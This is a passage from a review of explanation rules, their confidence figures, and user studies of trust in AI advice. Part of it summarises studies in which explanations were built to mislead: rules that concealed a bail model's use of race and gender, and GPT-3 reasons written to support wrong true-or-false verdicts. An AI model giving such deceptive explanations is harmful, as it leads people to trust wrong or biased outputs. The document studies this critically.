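| Data (number of features) | Model confidence in the explained case | Ordinary explanation: guaranteed confidence | Ordinary explanation: features | Strictest setting: guaranteed confidence | Strictest setting: features |
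|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (14) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushrooms (22) | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Telescope signals (10) | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Spam (57) | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

The ordinary explanations guaranteed little more than the chosen class. The new ones were 44% longer for spam and more than twice as long for mushrooms. Chagas and colleagues still call the increase modest, since about six extra conditions for spam are only a tenth of the 57 features. A longer rule applies to fewer cases and is harder to use, although crowd workers in the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues tended to find longer mushroom rules more plausible.

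Stronger guarantees did not always require longer rules. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the program found an explanation of the same length with a higher guaranteed minimum.

The minimum may be too low, because the solver includes every combination of values, even some that never occur. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) excludes impossible cases by adding background facts, such as that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000. A guaranteed minimum of 89% also doesn't mean that the model is right at least 89% of the time, since models can be overconfident.

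In *ReasonX* (2026), which compares several explanation programs, "minimum confidence" for Anchors is instead the required level of agreement with the model. Raising it had a similar drawback, as the rules became longer and covered fewer cases.

### Putting a range on the agreement

Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, replace the single figure for agreement with a range. They set aside some cases that played no part in training the model or finding the rules. For each rule, they select the *n* cases that meet its conditions, run the model on them, and count the *k* cases for which the output matches the rule's conclusion. The limits are:

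lower = *k*/(*n* + 1)  upper = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

The formulas add to the group one new case for which the model's output is unknown. If that output differs from the rule's conclusion, *k* of the *n* + 1 cases match, and if it agrees, *k* + 1 match. The range is always 1/(*n* + 1) wide, so a rule that applies to none of the reserved cases (*n* = 0) gets a range from 0% to 100%.

One of their rules classifies a breast tumor as benign if its cells are uniform in size and shape, with a confidence of 99.69% to 99.79%. These limits correspond to 963 matches out of 965 cases and describe how often the model classified such tumors as benign. A reader could easily mistake them for the probability that such a tumor is harmless. Comparing the rule with the recorded diagnoses instead of the model's outputs would have answered the medical question.

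The range is also much narrower than an ordinary margin of error. For nine matches out of ten, it runs from 82% to 91%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. The Venn range shows only the effect of one more case, whereas the Wilson interval reflects uncertainty about the true rate. Readers who mistook the Venn range for a margin of error would put too much trust in rules based on few cases.

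Alkhatib and colleagues used the method on 12 datasets to compare Anchors rules with association rules built by recombining the Anchors rules' conditions. The association rules had narrower ranges on average. For the bank marketing data, the average width was 1 percentage point for association rules and 38 for Anchors rules, so many of the Anchors rules must have covered almost none of the reserved cases. When Alkhatib and colleagues gave more weight to rules that covered more cases, the Anchors average fell from 38 to 0.2 points, and the two methods no longer differed significantly across all the datasets.

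The comparison was also uneven. The association rules had to meet minimum confidence and support, and on some datasets they left up to 40% of cases without a rule, whereas Anchors supplied one for practically every case.

### How the choice of neighborhood changes a rule

The Venn range is calculated for a given rule and doesn't measure whether the program could have produced a different one. Many explanation programs generate artificial cases similar to the one they are explaining, run the model on them, and fit a small decision tree to the results. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, point out that the size and shape of this neighborhood of similar cases, and how the program samples from it, all affect the rule. Equally reasonable choices can give different rules for the same case.

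The rule shown to the user normally doesn't mention the neighborhood. A program might find that, among mushrooms similar to the one in question, the model classifies those with caps under 10 cm wide as edible. The user sees only "IF the cap is under 10 cm THEN edible", which may fail for most other mushrooms. Bobek and Mozolewski write that such rules create an "illusion of global validity". They did not test this on users, and they think it is rarely feasible to show people a neighborhood with many dimensions.

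They measure instability indirectly, by looking for contradictions between the rules for similar cases. For a given case, they take its *k* nearest neighbors in the data, each of which has its own rule. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and at least 1% of the neighbors that either rule covers are covered by both. The strength of a contradiction is:

overlap × (0.5 + 0.3*F* + 0.2*C*)

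*F* measures how far the rules use the same features, and *C* depends on the rules' confidence. Suppose that one rule covers 10 of the 20 nearest neighbors, another covers 8, and they share 6. Together they cover 12, so the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. The contradiction's strength is then between 0.25 and 0.5. A rule's score is the average strength over all its neighbors' rules, counting those that don't contradict it as zero. If 2 of the 20 neighbors' rules contradicted it with a strength of 0.5, its score would be 0.05.

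Average contradiction scores on six datasets ranged from 0.007 to 0.057. Bobek and Mozolewski then narrowed the conflicting rules by adding conditions, which lowered the scores by only 10.6% on average. In a separate test on coal-mining machinery, they adjusted the program's rules to fit rules written by experts, and the score fell by 69%. They describe predictive "fidelity" as almost unchanged on the six datasets, but they calculated it from the true labels, so it measures how well the rules predict the data rather than how closely they match the model.

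Two rules can each have high agreement with the model and still contradict each other. Suppose the rule "IF odor is foul THEN poisonous" covers 2,000 mushrooms and agrees with the model for 1,900 of them, or 95%. If 100 of the 2,000 also have green spots, and the model classifies 95 of those as edible, then the rule "IF odor is foul AND spots are green THEN edible" also has 95% agreement. A foul-smelling mushroom with green spots fits both rules, and a user shown only one of them would see 95% in either case.

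Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, partly because Anchors requires rules to have high precision. Siala and colleagues found that Anchors does not prevent them. Their test counts two rules as conflicting if any possible case, however rare, meets the conditions of both. Users may therefore seldom encounter a contradiction, but the rules cannot be treated as a consistent set.

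### Scores that compare candidate rules

Some programs choose from a fixed list of rules and report how well the chosen rule fits compared with the others. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, FLUENT. Experts write rules such as "a green metallic bee has a green head and thorax, pollen on its hind legs and no fuzzy body hair". One model predicts the type of bee in a photograph, and others predict whether each visible feature is present. FLUENT scores each rule by how likely those predictions would be if the rule were true, given each model's error rate.

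The "confidence" it displays is the chosen rule's share of the total score. If three rules score 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the best one gets 60%. Removing the rule that scored 0.03 would raise that to 86% for the same photograph. The shares also add up to 100% when none of the rules fits, for example when the insect is a wasp. Each score uses only the features its rule mentions, which can favor shorter rules.

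Mirhaji and colleagues tested the program with 12 backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into numerical features. For each backbone, they compared the average displayed figure with the share of images for which the program chose the correct rule. The program usually chose the correct rule more often with backbones that had higher average figures. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.92 on artificial images and 0.64 on photographs of bees.

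They state that this does not show that the figure can identify individual errors. Suppose one backbone leads to the correct rule for 95% of images and always displays 95%, while another is right for 70% and always displays 70%. Each backbone's average figure would match its accuracy, but the figure would be the same for its right and wrong answers.

Even a higher average confidence figure did not always mean that a backbone chose the correct rule more often. On the bee photographs, one backbone averaged 96.7% but chose the correct rule for only 85.8% of images, while another averaged 94.7% and chose it for 98.2%. The bee results are weaker evidence than the artificial ones because Mirhaji and colleagues took the correct rule from the type of bee without checking which features were visible in each photograph. They advise against using an untested cutoff on the figure to decide which explanations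 to show.

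## Model confidence and other uncertainty cues shown with an explanation

People usually follow a model's prediction more often when its confidence is high. In an experiment on loan applications, participants did so even though the high-confidence predictions were right less often than the low-confidence ones. Such experiments mainly measure whether people accept a prediction. They provide less evidence on whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones, and very little on whether people find the explanation plausible.

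### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 online participants to accept or reject loan applications, each described by eleven attributes. One group saw only the application. A second also saw a model's recommendation, its model confidence, and its accuracy on test data, which was 83%. Four other groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation:

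- the three most similar past applications
- a chart of SHAP values, which show how much each attribute counted for or against the recommendation
- an Anchors rule, with its precision and coverage in separate columns
- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite recommendation

Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. They earned 12 pence for each correct decision in the second set and rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7.

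High model confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant followed the recommendation, and was associated with slightly lower difficulty ratings, by about 0.4 points. No explanation significantly affected decision accuracy at the 1% level Cau and Spano had chosen. Counterfactuals came closest (p = .015), although participants found them harder to understand than SHAP charts. The effect of model confidence did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation, so there is no sign that seeing a rule made people more or less responsive to model confidence.

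### When model confidence was high and the model was wrong

An appendix to the article lists how often participants followed each of the eight recommendations. The percentages match whole numbers of people out of 240, the number of participants in the five groups that saw recommendations.

| Recommendation | Model confidence | Model right or wrong | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
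| Accept | High | Right | 90% |
| Reject | High | Right | 85% |
| Accept | High | Wrong | 85% |
| Reject | High | Wrong | 73% |
| Accept | Low | Right | 71% |
| Accept | Low | Right | 56% |
| Reject | Low | Right | 44% |
| Accept | Low | Wrong | 72% |

When model confidence was high, participants followed the wrong recommendations 79% of the time on average, and the correct ones 88% of the time. When it was low, they followed the one wrong recommendation more often than any of the correct ones. Overall, 52% of their decisions were correct, compared with the 62.5% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

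Model confidence was a poor guide in this experiment. Only two of the four high-confidence recommendations were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. The practice applications had the same mix, so participants could have noticed this from the feedback, though they had only eight cases to learn from. Cau and Spano deliberately included this many errors to study over-reliance. If high-confidence predictions had been right more often than low-confidence ones, as designers normally intend, the same habit would have improved people's decisions.

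The low percentages were also odd. They ranged from 9% to 43%, but a model choosing between two options can't give its own choice a probability below 50%. Cau and Spano converted a measure of the model's uncertainty into a score from 0 to 100, so the figure was not the probability that the recommendation was right. A participant who read "20%" as that probability should have done the opposite of what the model recommended. Accepting the four high-confidence recommendations and reversing the four low-confidence ones would have produced only three correct decisions out of eight.

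It's also uncertain how much of the difference was due to the display. More people followed each high-confidence recommendation than followed any low-confidence one, which would happen only once in 70 times if the order were random. But Cau and Spano did not show the same application with different confidence figures. The applications the model was confident about may also have looked clearer to people, who would then have agreed with the model more often and found the decision easier even without seeing a percentage. The decisions of the group that saw no recommendations could help settle this, but the appendix does not list them.

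### A reanalysis of two experiments

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined part of the loan data with data from their earlier experiment on job applications, giving 242 participants in total. They compared "local" explanations, which show how much each attribute counted in one prediction, with "model-centric" ones, which are meant to describe the whole model.

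These labels fit the comparison only loosely. For the loan data, the "model-centric" explanations were Anchors rules, but an Anchors rule explains a single prediction, just as a SHAP chart does. Only the explanations for the hiring data included summaries of the whole model. Participants in the hiring experiment also had to request explanations, while those in the loan experiment saw them automatically.

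The main analysis covered 1,066 decisions in which the model was right. High model confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and local explanations multiplied them by 1.46. The regression coefficients correspond to these percentages of correct decisions:

| | Low model confidence | High model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or summary of the model | 49% | 73% |
| SHAP-type explanation | 59% | 81% |

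These percentages can't show whether people made better judgements. When the model is right and there are only two options, the correct decision is to agree with the model, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 100%.

For example, suppose a model is right about 70 of 100 applications and people follow half of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. They make 50 correct decisions. If a new display leads them to follow 80% of recommendations, again whether right or wrong, they make 62 correct decisions (56 by accepting right recommendations and 6 by rejecting wrong ones). Their accuracy rises from 50% to 80% where the model is right and falls from 50% to 20% where it is wrong. An analysis of only the applications the model got right would make the display look very successful, although people had become no better at spotting errors.

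Cau and Spano planned to analyze all the decisions in which the model was wrong, with model confidence as one of the predictors, but they report results only for those with low model confidence. Their best evidence on wrong predictions with high model confidence is therefore still the two loan applications in which 73% and 85% of participants followed the model.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano measured it with a six-item questionnaire. In the reanalysis, they conclude that local explanations helped people with a low need for cognition avoid following wrong low-confidence recommendations, but made people with a high need for cognition more likely to follow them. They suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use a detailed explanation to convince themselves that a wrong recommendation is right.

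The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 133 decisions, with a p-value of .041 for the difference between the two effects. The ratio that measures this difference is 5.16, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 25. The percentages in the text also disagree with the regression table:

| Followed a wrong, low-confidence recommendation | Percentages in the text | Calculated from the regression table (hiring task) |
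|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition, model-centric explanation | 28% | 81% |
| Low need for cognition, local explanation | 11% | 62% |
| High need for cognition, model-centric explanation | 17% | 67% |
| High need for cognition, local explanation | 24% | 80% |

The text and the table show the same crossover, but most people rejected the model's mistakes according to the text, while most accepted them according to the table. The table is more believable, because 72% of participants in the full loan experiment followed its one mistaken recommendation.

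The article also describes its measure of need for cognition (NFC) in three ways, as a split at the median, a standardized score, and "binary NFC tails". The last term suggests that the analysis left out people with middling scores. In the full loan experiment, need for cognition had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .78) or difficulty (p = .47). Designers would need a replication before giving different explanations to people with different scores.

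### Model confidence beside rules for stock trading

*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested model confidence with rules on a harder task. The 184 participants, who had little or no trading experience, decided whether to buy, sell or hold stocks. Each made four decisions: one without an explanation, one with similar past days, one with SHAP values and one with a rule. The rule appeared as a table, with a column showing how much the rule's precision would fall without each condition.

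The model predicted whether a price would rise or fall over the next week. It was right about 71% of the time on test data, but only half the time in the cases chosen for the experiment. Low model confidence ranged from 12% to 55%, and high confidence from 75% to 90%.

Cau and colleagues conclude that SHAP values and rules encourage appropriate trust when model confidence is high. They report how often participants agreed with right predictions for these two kinds of explanation, and their regression coefficients imply the remaining rates:

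| Agreement with the model | No explanation | Similar past days | SHAP values | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, low model confidence | 46% | 46% | 33% | 39% |
| Model right, high model confidence | 39% | 39% | 46% | 55% |
| Model wrong, low model confidence | 37% | 48% | 52% | 55% |
| Model wrong, high model confidence | 63% | 53% | 41% | 54% |

When people saw a rule, they agreed with the model's correct predictions more often if its confidence was high (55% compared with 39%), but high confidence made almost no difference when the model was wrong. Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong predictions much more often when confidence was high (63% compared with 37%). These results suggest that rules help people use model confidence selectively.

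Participants who saw a rule and high model confidence agreed with right and wrong predictions almost equally often, so they could not tell them apart. About half their decisions were correct, no better than chance. This looks like an improvement only because about 42% were correct when they saw a rule and low model confidence. Cau and colleagues recommend leaving out the explanation when model confidence is low.

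Each percentage in the table comes from only about 46 decisions, so its margin of error is around 14 percentage points. The claim that rules worked better than similar past days at high model confidence is also weak. People decided correctly 50.5% of the time with rules and 43.0% with similar past days, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 92 decisions of each kind. The regression compared each kind of explanation only with no explanation.

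An explanation can signal uncertainty even without a percentage, because a weak or strange explanation may make people doubt the prediction. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues explored this with 659 people who identified handwritten digits and 665 who judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Each person saw one style of explanation or none. Examples were the most persuasive style, even when the model was wrong, while the effects of the other two styles depended on the task and the model's uncertainty. Examples may be more persuasive for digits than for stocks because people can compare two images at a glance but must check several indicators to compare two trading days.

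### The same predictions with and without model confidence

In the loan and stock experiments, everyone who saw a prediction also saw the model's confidence in it. The results can therefore be used to compare the effects of high and low confidence values, but not to measure the effect of adding confidence to a display that lacked it.

Cau and Spano describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and others in which people predicted incomes with the help of a model. Participants were more likely to follow the model when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that seeing the confidence figures made their predictions more accurate. In a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin on speed dating, the effect of model confidence also depended on how accurate participants thought the model was overall.

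Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) tested the display directly in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*. They asked 200 crowd workers to read film plots and decide whether a model had assigned the right genres. Each worker used four versions of the interface, with ten films in each. One version showed only the plot, one added the model's confidence for each genre, one could highlight the sentences that had influenced the model, and one had both features. Every set of films appeared in all four versions, so differences between films could not explain the results. The model was right about half the films in each set.

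| | Plot only | Model confidence | Highlighted sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the model was right | 81% | 82% | 80% | 83% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 66% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Correct decisions | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Felt they understood the predictions (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.78 | 5.59 | 5.53 |

The second row follows from the other agreement rates that Qu and colleagues report. Adding model confidence did not change how often workers accepted predictions or how accurate the workers were. It did make them feel that they understood the predictions better, and they felt surer of their decisions when they agreed with the model. Highlighted sentences seemed to help them reject mistakes, but the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only when highlights and model confidence were shown together.

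This result is consistent with the finding that people follow high-confidence predictions more often. Seeing the figures could have made workers accept some predictions more readily and others less, leaving the average unchanged. If that shift had favored right predictions over wrong ones, the workers' accuracy should have improved, but it stayed the same.

The task may have made the figures hard to use. A film counted as right only if all its genres were right, but the percentages were for individual genres. If two genres each had a model confidence of 70% and were independent, the chance that both were right would be only 49%. A worker who saw two reassuring figures might well have accepted the film anyway. Designers can also express model confidence with ranges, words or graphics, and the results for percentages may not apply to these.

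### Accepting a prediction and finding a rule plausible

These experiments support one assumption about rule confidence, that a percentage beside a machine's output can influence people's choices, as it probably did in the film-rule experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues. But model confidence describes a prediction, not the rule offered to explain it. A loan officer might reject an application because model confidence is 85%, but find the accompanying rule absurd. Another might find the rule convincing but know of a reason to make an exception.

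High model confidence could even make people pay less attention to the rule. In the stock experiment, participants ranked the charts and the model's prediction as equally helpful when model confidence was high, and the charts ahead of the prediction when it was low. They ranked the explanation last in both cases. The results of the loan experiment are less clear. When Cau and Spano divided the rankings by model confidence, the explanation tied with the model's information when confidence was low and ranked behind it when confidence was high. When they divided the same participants by need for cognition, the explanation ranked ahead of the model's information in both groups. These results can't all be correct if they come from the same rankings.

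The loan experiment's rule group saw precision and coverage, which are closer to rule confidence than model confidence is. But no group saw the same rules without these figures, and participants did not rate the rules' plausibility. In the free comments, 12 participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that the rules were hard to understand and lacked reasoning. One participant said that some rules had more information than others, which made the choices slightly harder.

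### Explanations and the reliability of the explainer

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, come closer to measuring plausibility by asking how strongly people believed a claim. In their five experiments, participants read five claims about topics such as vaccines, Swiss neutrality and the Black Death, with or without an explanation, and rated how sure they were of each claim from 0% to 100%. The experiments did not involve machine learning.

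In the first experiment, the claims had no named source. In the others, they came from a character in a dialogue. Experiments 4 and 5 also varied the character's expertise. For example, the claim about the Black Death came from either a senior researcher in global health or a high school student.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief without an explanation | Belief with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
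| 1: no named source | 130 | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| 2: source in a dialogue | 52 | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| 3: the same dialogues | 121 (about half rated belief) | 53.8% | 69.6% |
| 4: non-expert source | 80 | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| 4: expert source | 81 | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| 5: non-expert source | 481 | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| 5: expert source | 478 | 64.8% | 70.0% |

Explanations increased belief in every experiment, even though they did not always contain evidence. One claim was that quarantines ended the Black Death. The explanation described how people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country, but gave no reason to think that this had stopped the disease.

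Tešić and Hahn found that explanations raised belief more when they came from non-experts than from experts. In Experiment 5, the increase was about 11 points for non-experts and 5 points for experts, a statistically significant difference (p = .003). The difference was not significant in Experiment 4, which had a smaller sample.

Explanations raised belief less when they came from experts, probably because people already assume an expert has good grounds for a claim. Belief in experts was also higher to begin with and had less room to rise, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Converting the averages to odds, which roughly corrects for the limited room, still gives an increase of about 58% for non-experts and 27% for experts. Participants believed an expert who gave no explanation slightly more than a non-expert who gave one.

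Explanations also made the speaker seem more reliable. In Experiment 2, the average reliability rating was 45% without an explanation and 58% with one. Tešić and Hahn calculate that this increase accounted for about 90% of the explanation's effect on belief. The calculation assumes that people believed the claim because they saw the speaker as reliable, but they could also have trusted the speaker because they found the claim convincing. Experiment 3 asked each person about either the claim or the speaker's reliability and found both effects again, so participants had not simply copied one answer into the other, but it could not show which judgement came first.

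If people treat a model like a human source, a rule should increase their belief in a prediction more when model confidence is 55% than when it is 95%. That may not happen, because a percentage for one prediction differs from a speaker's general expertise, and a program that generates a rule may not seem to understand the subject. Tešić and Hahn also used only explanations that people in earlier research had rated as good, while many machine-learned rules sound odd.

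Even if the comparison holds, it concerns belief in the prediction (this mushroom is poisonous), not belief in the rule (foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous). Rule confidence could affect the two differently. A figure that reveals the rule's exceptions might make the rule less convincing but still leave the prediction more convincing than it was with no explanation. An experiment would need to ask about the prediction and the rule separately, and show the same prediction and rule with different figures for model confidence and rule confidence.

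## When a convincing explanation is wrong

People can find an explanation convincing even when it misdescribes the model, supports a false conclusion or contains no information. In the study with the clearest evidence, most law students trusted a biased model when the rules explaining it left out race and gender. Other studies mostly support the same conclusion, but some of their main findings are weaker than they first appear.

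### Rules that hid a model's use of race and gender

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go free until the trial. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a released defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then took the records of about 32,000 defendants and deliberately built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and missed court dates.

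The model consisted of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. They also had a program write three sets of explanation rules that imitated the model's outputs, and specified which features to include or leave out. Each of 41 students saw one version, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

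| What students saw | Race and gender in the rules | Jail time and missed court dates in the rules | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation rules | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation rules | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation rules | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. About one student in ten trusted it when race and gender appeared in the rules, and most trusted it when they did not. The percentages are rough because only about ten students saw each version. (The other figures imply that exactly ten saw the last version, which would make 88% impossible.) Still, the gap between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance. The gap between 70% and 88% could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that adding the features students wanted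 made any difference.

Rules can match a model's outputs without mentioning its features if other features carry the same information. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, and a rule about one agrees perfectly with a model that uses only the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a result for less extreme cases. Applied to this model, it means that some set of rules without race and gender disagrees with the model in at most this share of cases:

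*e* + 2*r* + *a*

Here *e* is the disagreement between the model and the best explanation rules of any kind. The second term, *r*, is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that does not use race or gender. The third, *a*, is the extra disagreement from keeping race and gender out of the rules that explain the substitute. If *e* is 1% and *r* and *a* are 0.5% each, some rules hide race and gender and still match at least 97.5% of the model's outputs.

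According to the article, each version came with its agreement figure. All the figures were above 97%, so the study can't show how they affected trust. But even with an accurate figure of 98%, most students trusted a model they would probably have rejected if they had seen how it worked. The remaining 2% could also matter, because the test data contained about 8,000 defendants and the last set of rules would have disagreed with the model about some 144 of them. The agreement figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether these were mainly people whose race had changed the model's prediction.

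### Made-up explanations for song contest predictions

A plausible explanation does not always make people follow a prediction. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants could read the lyrics and listen to 20 seconds of each song. They then saw predictions they believed came from an AI system and could change their answers.

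The AI system was fictitious, and its predictions came from the researchers' software. They were right half the time and contradicted about half of each participant's guesses. Half of the participants also saw "bogus" explanations written by ChatGPT. For each song, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most.

In Spillner and colleagues' study, seven of the 40 people who saw explanations changed at least one answer, compared with ten of the 40 who did not. This gap could easily be due to chance, and on average both groups adopted only 8% of the AI's predictions that contradicted their own guesses. The data therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that people who saw explanations were slightly less likely to follow the AI's suggestions. The group with explanations had also taken longer over its first guesses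 and got more of them right (70% compared with 63%), so it may have had less reason to change them.

Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Only two called them implausible, and three were unsure. Participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the song's tempo.

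People who saw explanations also reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 in the other group. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, so this difference may also be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that many participants kept an answer they had already committed to, even though they found the argument against it reasonable.

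### Persuasive explanations for wrong advice

An explanation can describe a system correctly and still support a wrong answer. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), healthy volunteers imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with advice from a computer. Some saw a rule with the advice, some saw similar past situations, and some saw no explanation. In the article's example rule, the system recommends a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have recommended a normal dose if it were above 30 degrees.

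Van der Waa and colleagues define the persuasive power of an explanation as its capacity to convince a user to follow advice, whether or not the advice is correct. They expected rules to have little persuasive power. A rule shows where the system draws the line between two doses, but gives no reason to think the line is in the right place. They expected past situations to be more persuasive, because these showed the same advice working before.

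Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of how the system behaved, but neither kind improved their decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this was because the explanations gave only the details of a single decision and not the reasoning behind it. Someone who learns that the system switches doses at a certain temperature can predict its next recommendation, but still doesn't know whether temperature should affect the dose.

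Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that were meant to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, they asked 1,192 people to judge 20 statements each. About half the people judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

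In one false headline, Planned Parenthood was planning an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because the organization had announced a nationwide bus tour. A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

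Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how much room the ratings had to move. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Honest explanations may have looked less persuasive because they often confirmed what people already believed.

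At least one of the trivia items was also mislabeled. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation had learned something correct. This does not affect the figures for headlines.

Few personal qualities protected people from deceptive explanations. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Faulty logic reduced the effect, with belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower when the verdict did not follow from the reasons (p = .02). The article once describes this as an increase, but the coefficient and the article's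 conclusions show a decrease. The p-value is probably too small because the analysis assumed independent errors, although each person rated 20 statements.

Looking for faulty logic would not help much with explanation rules, because the argument is valid for any rule whose conditions the case meets, however bad the rule is. For example, if foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous and this mushroom smells foul, it follows that this mushroom is poisonous. The reader still needs to know whether the rule is true, and the logic can't show that.

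### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined why explanations might lead people to follow a model's mistakes. Its 200 participants decided whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They first decided alone, then saw a model's answer and could switch. About half also saw SHAP values showing how much each feature counted. The researchers altered some of the data so that the model was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times.

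After the tasks, participants rated how clear the model's reasoning was, how competent they thought the model was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to separate three routes from perceived clarity to accepting wrong answers:

| Route from perceived clarity to accepting wrong answers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Through greater trust in the model's competence | +0.21 |
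| Through giving the model more responsibility | +0.22 |
| Directly, with trust and responsibility held constant | −0.26 |
| Total | +0.17 |

They interpret this as a conflict between two effects of explanations. Seeing the model's reasoning more clearly can help people spot its mistakes. It can also make the model seem more competent and make people feel less responsible, and this second effect was larger.

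These figures concern how clear people thought the model's reasoning was, not whether they had seen an explanation. The correlation between seeing explanations and accepting wrong answers was only 0.105, not statistically significant with 200 people. In the statistical model, explanations raised perceived clarity by 0.19, so their effect on wrong answers was about 0.03 (0.19 × 0.17). The order of events is also uncertain, since people may have followed the model's advice first and then rated it as more competent to justify their choices. The study offers a reasonable account of how explanations could cause over-reliance, but does not establish that they did so here.

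### Explanations that contain no information

Circular explanations only repeat what they are supposed to explain. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people that tested whether technical language makes such explanations more satisfying. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can produce visible light. The technical version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

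Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. Replacing ordinary words with jargon, without making the explanation longer, still raised satisfaction by 0.40 points, although people found the explanation harder to understand. For explanations that described each step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no significant difference to satisfaction, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered it by 0.39 points.

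Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar terms fill it. Participants rated circular explanations as having smaller gaps when the explanations contained jargon. Participants can't have learned much from the terms, because the effect also appeared with invented words such as "dryholysis". Jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but it didn't make the complete ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise alone therefore can't explain why jargon made circular explanations more satisfying.

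The effect shrank when people had to use the explanation. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required the missing information. In another, they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, and their satisfaction with the jargon version then fell by 0.42 points. Both tasks probably helped by making people notice that the technical terms did not explain how the process worked.

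Spillner and colleagues cite a related 2019 study of AI systems, in which Eiband and others found that "placebic" explanations, which justify an output without conveying any information, could increase trust about as much as real ones.

### Could a percentage work like jargon?

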